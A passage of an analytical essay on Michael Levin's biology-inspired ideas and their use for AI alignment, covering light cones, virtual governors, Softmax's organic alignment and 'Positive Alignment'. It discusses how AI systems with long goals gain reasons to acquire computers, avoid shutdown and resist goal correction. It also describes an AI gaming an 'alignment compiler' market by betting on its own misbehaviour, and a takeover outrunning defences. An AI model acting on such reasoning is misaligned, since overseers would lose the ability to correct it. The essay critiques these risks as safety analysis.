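On the standard genetic account, cancer begins when mutations damage the genes that control cell growth and division, and the fastest-growing lineages take over. This explains why inherited mutations and DNA-damaging chemicals raise the risk of cancer, and why the frogs had growths, which the researchers caused with a mutant gene. By itself it does not explain why changing the voltage made growths disappear. One proposed explanation, described in the review *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, is that the change increases the uptake of butyrate, a small molecule that slows cell division. This explanation does not involve goals. To add to it, Levin's vocabulary would have to lead researchers to further treatments that the chemistry alone would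 not.

### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

A thermostat has a tiny light cone, covering only the current temperature of one room. Adding a weekly heating schedule hardly enlarges it, because the thermostat still corrects only the current error.

A chess program is harder to place. It works towards checkmate many moves ahead, but its goal concerns only the board. The same moves would give it a horizon of minutes in a fast game and months in a game by post, so its horizon shouldn't be measured in hours. Pezzulo and Levin's cone can accommodate this because it has further dimensions, such as the complexity of the goal and the variety of means available. These need not grow together. They note that a honeybee navigates over long distances but has limited depth in time.

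Suppose an AI agent has a day to move a company's records to new software. Its goal covers many files and machines over a full day, so its cone is wider in ordinary space and time than the chess program's. But the underlying model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the goal may be kept mainly in a task description and notes that the agent rereads. As in the salamander, the whole system could then have a goal that no single step has.

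A researcher could adapt the flatworm experiment by altering some of those notes halfway through and seeing whether the agent restores the original aim or adopts the new one. If it seems to recover, she should disturb it again later, because the normal-looking worms passed every test except the voltage dye and a second cut. As in the James test, she should judge the agent by what it does rather than by the plans it writes down.

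In an undated conversation, *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, Levin gives much the same low estimate of current machines as he gave McShea, and adds that their parts are "pretty dumb". Pezzulo and Levin accept that generative AI can be flexible within tasks that people set, and that keeping a coherent goal over a long period is part of what defines an AI agent. But they think machines still lack goals tied to their own continued existence, components that are themselves agents, and the ability to rebuild themselves. Engineers, for instance, usually still choose a system's architecture and the score it is trained to improve. Pezzulo and Levin say that some of this is changing rapidly, and disclose that a company interested in bio-inspired AI funds research in Levin's laboratory.

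These gaps have more to do with where a machine's goals come from than with how large they are. Evolution supplied the plan of the salamander's leg, but that doesn't make building the leg a smaller goal.

### Measuring a goal, and whether large goals bring care

Nobody has yet quantified the light cone, and Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that the tools for measuring such things are unfinished. One approach would be to give a system problems set further and further in the future and find the point at which it stops acting to prevent them. An agent that backs up files today against a failure next month has a horizon of at least a month. But if it does nothing, it may be indifferent to the failure, unable to foresee it or unable to prevent it. The test therefore can't establish the maximum size of a system's goals, which is what anyone worried about safety needs to know.

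Pezzulo and Levin count a "radius of care" among the cone's dimensions and suggest that care and intelligence reinforce each other. In 2019 Levin imagined a being with a boundary so large that it was concerned with the individual welfare of a great many others, and he compared this to Buddhahood. The idea relies on two meanings of "care": regulating something and being concerned for its welfare. In the first sense, a farmer who wants no locusts still cares about locusts. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers die so that the fingers can separate. The body's goal covers these cells, but they don't benefit from it. A system with a wide light cone can look after many others, but it won't necessarily want to.

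One reason for an alignment researcher to fear wide goals is that a system with a goal for the next decade has more use for extra computers, and for being switched on tomorrow, than a system whose goal ends in a minute. This is true of almost any ten-year goal. The system also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, and small errors in the goal then matter much more. Pezzulo and Levin recommend machines that generate and sustain their own goals, with mechanisms to protect those goals. They mention that greater autonomy raises ethical issues, but do not discuss how a developer would correct a protected goal that turned out to be wrong.

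Levin told Perez that if AI causes a major problem, it will be because people refused to learn to relate to unfamiliar kinds of minds, not because of anything the AI did. Better understanding would prevent some conflicts, but not those in which both sides understand each other perfectly and need the same resources, as the drivers on Bloomin's narrow road do.

The chess program suggests that great skill does not require wide goals. A long task requires a long horizon, but only as long as the task itself. Pezzulo and Levin also say that narrowing a goal can be an intelligent response to circumstances. A developer could therefore try to build agents whose goals end when the task is done, as the salamander's tissue stops growing once the leg is complete.

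## How parts come to serve a whole, and what that offers AI alignment

In his 2025 talk at Google X, Levin showed an early embryo, a flat disc of perhaps 100,000 cells, and asked what people are counting when they say there is one embryo. He answered that they are counting alignment, since the cells normally all work towards building the same body.

As a graduate student, Levin made small scratches in the discs of duck embryos, which divided the cells into islands. Until the scratches healed, the islands had no contact with each other, and each began its own embryo, resulting in twins or triplets. He gave no figures for how often this happened, but he concludes that genes do not determine how many individuals a disc will produce.

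The ducks also show that his answer needs a further condition. Twin embryos build the same kind of duck from the same genes, so in one sense all their cells have the same target. They are two individuals because each group of cells corrects only its own errors, and a cell in one twin does nothing about a missing wing on the other. Cells form one individual when they work together on one particular body, which requires signals between them. By the same standard, a thousand copies of an AI model that cannot communicate with each other are a thousand agents with similar aims. If the copies can exchange messages and correct one another's work, they may become one agent with a goal larger than any copy's.

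### Virtual governors

A duck's cells reach a common outcome that no individual cell knows. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), the July preprint that Levin wrote with Lyons and Pio-Lopez, offers a general explanation. The explanation starts with a constraint on the whole that no part has to know about. For example, a body needs a certain shape, and an economy cannot use more copper than it has. When the whole departs from the constraint, some quantity shifts, such as a pattern of voltages or the price of copper. Levin and his co-authors call this system-level stress.

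The shift then reaches the parts and puts pressure on each one separately. A copper buyer doesn't need to hear about a flooded mine, because the higher price is enough to make her buy less. Each part acts to relieve its own pressure, and if the signals are good, this also relieves the pressure on the whole. The whole therefore behaves as if it had an objective. That objective is the virtual governor, and the parts serve it whether or not they understand or like it. They may even oppose one another, as a thumb opposes the fingers and rival firms compete.

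The preprint simulates the middle steps with cells on a grid that had to rearrange themselves into a target picture. Without stress sharing, misplaced cells got stuck among neighbours that were already in the right place. Letting stress spread made those neighbours move aside, so the misplaced cells could get through and the group formed the picture more successfully.

The term comes from electricity grids, where many generators together have to match a demand that none of them can see. Each has a governor, a device that adjusts its supply of steam or water according to the grid's frequency. Suppose that the normal frequency is 50 hertz and that every governor has a "droop" setting of 4 per cent. This means that a 4 per cent fall in frequency would make a generator add its entire rated output, and a smaller fall would make it add proportionally less. Now a great many people switch on their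 kettles. The extra load slows the generators slightly, and the frequency falls from 50.0 to 49.9 hertz:

extra output ÷ rated output = (0.1 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.04 = 0.05

Each generator with spare capacity adds 5 per cent of its rated output. If their ratings total 40,000 megawatts, they add 2,000 megawatts. If the kettles draw exactly that much, supply matches demand again and the frequency stops falling.

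The frequency settles at 49.9 hertz, though. The generators produce the extra 5 per cent of power only because the frequency is low, and they would withdraw it if the frequency returned to 50. Restoring 50 hertz takes a second step, which a control centre directs on most large grids. Engineers also chose the target and built it into every governor. So the grid shows how parts can balance a whole without knowing its total demand, but it is a poor example of a system without a central authority.

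### Whether there is any other route

Levin and his co-authors claim that when parts do not represent the goal of the whole, they can align only through signals about system-level stress, because they cannot respond to stress if no information about it reaches them. This is hard to deny, but its importance depends on what counts as a signal. They mean shared variables, such as prices and frequencies. In the distributed bubble sort that Levin studied with Zhang and Goldstein, each number is compared only with its neighbours, and no variable records how disordered the whole list is. Yet if someone shuffles the list, the algorithm will sort it again. Levin could reply that each comparison between neighbours carries a little information about the whole. But then any observation that helps a part to do the right thing is a signal, and the claim is true by definition.

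Parts that relieve their own pressure may also fail to form a whole with an objective. At a party, one guest might want to stand closer to another, who wants to keep away. Every move makes one of them more comfortable, but they may go round the room all evening. No single quantity falls with every move, because they keep returning to the same positions.

*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that respond to local incentives, suggests that such cases are not anomalies. For a system to be minimising one quantity, the incentives of all its parts must be slopes of a single landscape whose height is that quantity. A system that only moves downhill on this landscape can never return to an earlier state. In the paper's model, incentives fit such a landscape only in special circumstances, such as when the environment does not change. Anyone who attributes an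 objective to a market or a group of AI agents therefore has to check that it has one.

Levin and his co-authors find support in a voting theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They read it as showing that a rule for combining preferences can guarantee a rational group preference only if it behaves as if a single ranking determined the result. Arrow called the owner of that ranking a dictator, and they describe the virtual governor as a dictator spread across a system's signals.

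The comparison fails because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want, while a virtual governor is not one of the parts. When a salamander regrows a limb, the cells are not all obeying a single cell.

The theorem also assumes more than rationality. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Such a rule must have a dictator if it always respects unanimous preferences and if the group's ranking of two options never depends on how people rank a third. Without that last condition, a rule with no dictator is easy to find. One such rule for three options gives two points to each voter's first choice and one to the second. It always produces a consistent ranking, but oddly, the order of A and B can depend on where voters place C. If three voters rank A above B above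 C, and two rank B above C above A, then B beats A by seven points to six. If the two voters now move C to the bottom, A beats B by eight to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Research on voting is a better source of doubts about virtual governors, because it shows that coherent parts do not guarantee a coherent whole. Even when every voter's preferences are consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

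### Steering, rivalry and exit

Even a coherent objective can be a bad one. As the theory describes, the price of ivory rises as elephants become scarce, and the higher price attracts more poachers. Prices also leave out the needs of people who cannot pay, so a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread.

Levin and his co-authors write that a virtual governor will always determine whom AI systems serve, and that researchers now have to find out what it will value and why. They do not claim that governors are benevolent. Their argument covers only parts that do not represent the goal of the whole. It therefore leaves out AI agents that can read their company's strategy, or the law, and then work for or against it. Alignment researchers worry most about systems of this kind.

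They are optimistic about changing a governor's objective by changing the signals, as biologists do when they alter voltage patterns in flatworms and governments do when they tax pollution or subsidise research. They add that prices depend on voluntary participation, because a price stays informative only while people who think it is wrong are free to trade against it.

Two governors can compete for the same tissue. Levin and his co-authors suggest that this happened in the flatworms that looked normal but sometimes grew two heads when cut again. The description fits, but it does not help predict which governor will win in a given worm.

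Parts can also leave a whole, because their participation in a governor's plan depends on incentives. Levin thinks that in cancer, cells abandon the body. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* leaves the question of when agents reject their governor to future research. This is the central question for AI safety, because the most dangerous system would have little to gain by staying.

The same three researchers had suggested a way to keep AI systems inside a larger whole. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, April 2026) compares misalignment to what economists call an externality, a cost that one party imposes on another without the other's agreement. In the paper's example, Alice's loud parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If he pays her $15 to stop, each of them is $5 better off. An externality remains when an effect matters to someone's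 goals but lies beyond what that person can regulate, or in Levin's terms, outside their cognitive light cone. The researchers see cancer as the same failure.

As a remedy, Lyons and colleagues propose an "alignment compiler". It is based on a scheme in which a central bank adjusts its policy until traders in a futures market expect national income to grow at the target rate. The bank doesn't need a detailed model of the economy, because the traders have a financial reason to reveal what they know. The compiler would use similar markets to get AI systems to reveal what people must do for the systems to behave well.

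This arrangement fails if a trader controls the outcome. An AI system that can decide whether to misbehave could bet that it will, then misbehave and collect. Bob's bargain also works only if Alice stops the parties once he has paid and cannot simply take his money. Courts and police enforce those conditions between neighbours, but a market would not restrain an AI system powerful enough to ignore courts and police.

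### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, another founder of Softmax, also takes the body as a model for AI. He contrasts "organic alignment" with hierarchical alignment, in which people control an AI system from above. Softmax has called the hierarchical approach a trap because it works less well as AI gets stronger. In organic alignment, agents keep themselves aligned as members of a shared whole, as cells do. Shear expects agents to get better at this as they become more intelligent. The drawback is that an agent never finishes aligning itself and can make a mistake at any step. Shear compares the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups.

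The comparison is attractive because a tumour starts small, while a successful coup can transfer all the power overnight. But it assumes that the rest of the system can contain a member that goes wrong. On Twitter, a critic asked Shear whether his approach would still work if attack were much easier than defence. Shear replied that cells need to be good at staying aligned and that a body also needs an immune system for when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI that tries to take control of everything has already become cancerous. The critic answered that if attackers had too great an advantage, the defence would be flimsy and give people a false sense of security.

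The critic's argument is stronger. Calling a takeover cancerous describes what has gone wrong but doesn't identify who would stop it. An immune system usually has years to catch a tumour that began as one cell, whereas software can copy itself in minutes. If the defenders are copies of the same model, they may also have the same flaw.

A more varied population would help with that last problem. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a paper in *PNAS Nexus* that uses mathematical arguments to conclude that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment of a sufficiently general AI. The researchers propose many AI systems, each partly aligned to different human values, that compete, cooperate and limit one another's extremes, with none allowed to dominate. This could work well against slow harms but would do less against a system that can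 cause a disaster before the others react.

Cells also have an evolutionary reason to serve the body that AI agents lack. Nearly all the cells in an animal's body have the same genes, and those genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. A cell that stops cooperating usually dies when the body does. People and AI systems don't share a fate in this way, so designers would have to create a substitute. Softmax points out that evolution has relied on organic alignment more often than on any other kind. But evolution cannot plan from the top down, so its record is weak evidence about whether planning would work better. Being part of a whole can also be bad for the part, as it is for the cells that die between an embryo's fingers.

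Shear's organic alignment clearly resembles Levin's work, and there is documented contact beyond Levin's links with Bloomin and Goldstein. Lyons and colleagues thank Shear for comments on a draft of their April preprint, and Softmax has listed Levin among its collaborators. None of this establishes that Shear took the idea from Levin, and writers have compared societies to bodies since ancient Rome.

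### Whose values

Lyons and colleagues regard alignment as mainly an engineering problem. They think it depends only on whether signals coordinate what agents do, not on how well the agents' values match. Levin takes almost the opposite position in his essay on AI alignment, where he says he thinks people must choose which of their conflicting values to aim for and state their choice. He adds that the same is true of raising a child, and that the values of whole ecosystems are no more uniform than people's.

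The two positions are compatible if people choose the values when they design the signals. Somebody has to decide which activities to tax, whose losses count and who may trade. The engineering then only moves the choice of values into the design, where it may be harder to notice.

Levin also thinks it is hypocritical, and perhaps futile, to expect AI systems to be more ethical and cooperative than the people they work with. He warns that trying to change something deeply often changes the person who tries, and that nobody has worked out how far people should let AI change them. These are good questions, but a developer could not easily turn them into a test.

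*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) repeats his argument about values almost word for word. Levin is one of its sixteen authors, along with researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Because people disagree about flourishing, it proposes many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single authority. Communities and users would choose among rival sets of values to add to a general model. A parent, for example, might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

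Laukkonen and colleagues accept that avoiding harm is easier to measure and is "justifiable regardless of the values at stake". They also think safety work could still work under some central direction, whereas a central attempt to define the good life would end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

That distinction is the best reply to Levin's essay. People can agree on limits without agreeing on how to live. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about nearly every aspect of how to run a society, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. People of incompatible religions all have reason to want AI systems not to help anyone start a pandemic. Developers can work on preventing such catastrophes before philosophers agree on what a flourishing life is.

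People don't fully agree on limits either. Levin lists physical safety among the values that some cultures reject. People who all dread a pandemic may still disagree about how much scientific freedom or privacy to give up to make one slightly less likely. A company that stops its model from answering certain questions about viruses has taken a side in that dispute, and Levin is right that it should say so.
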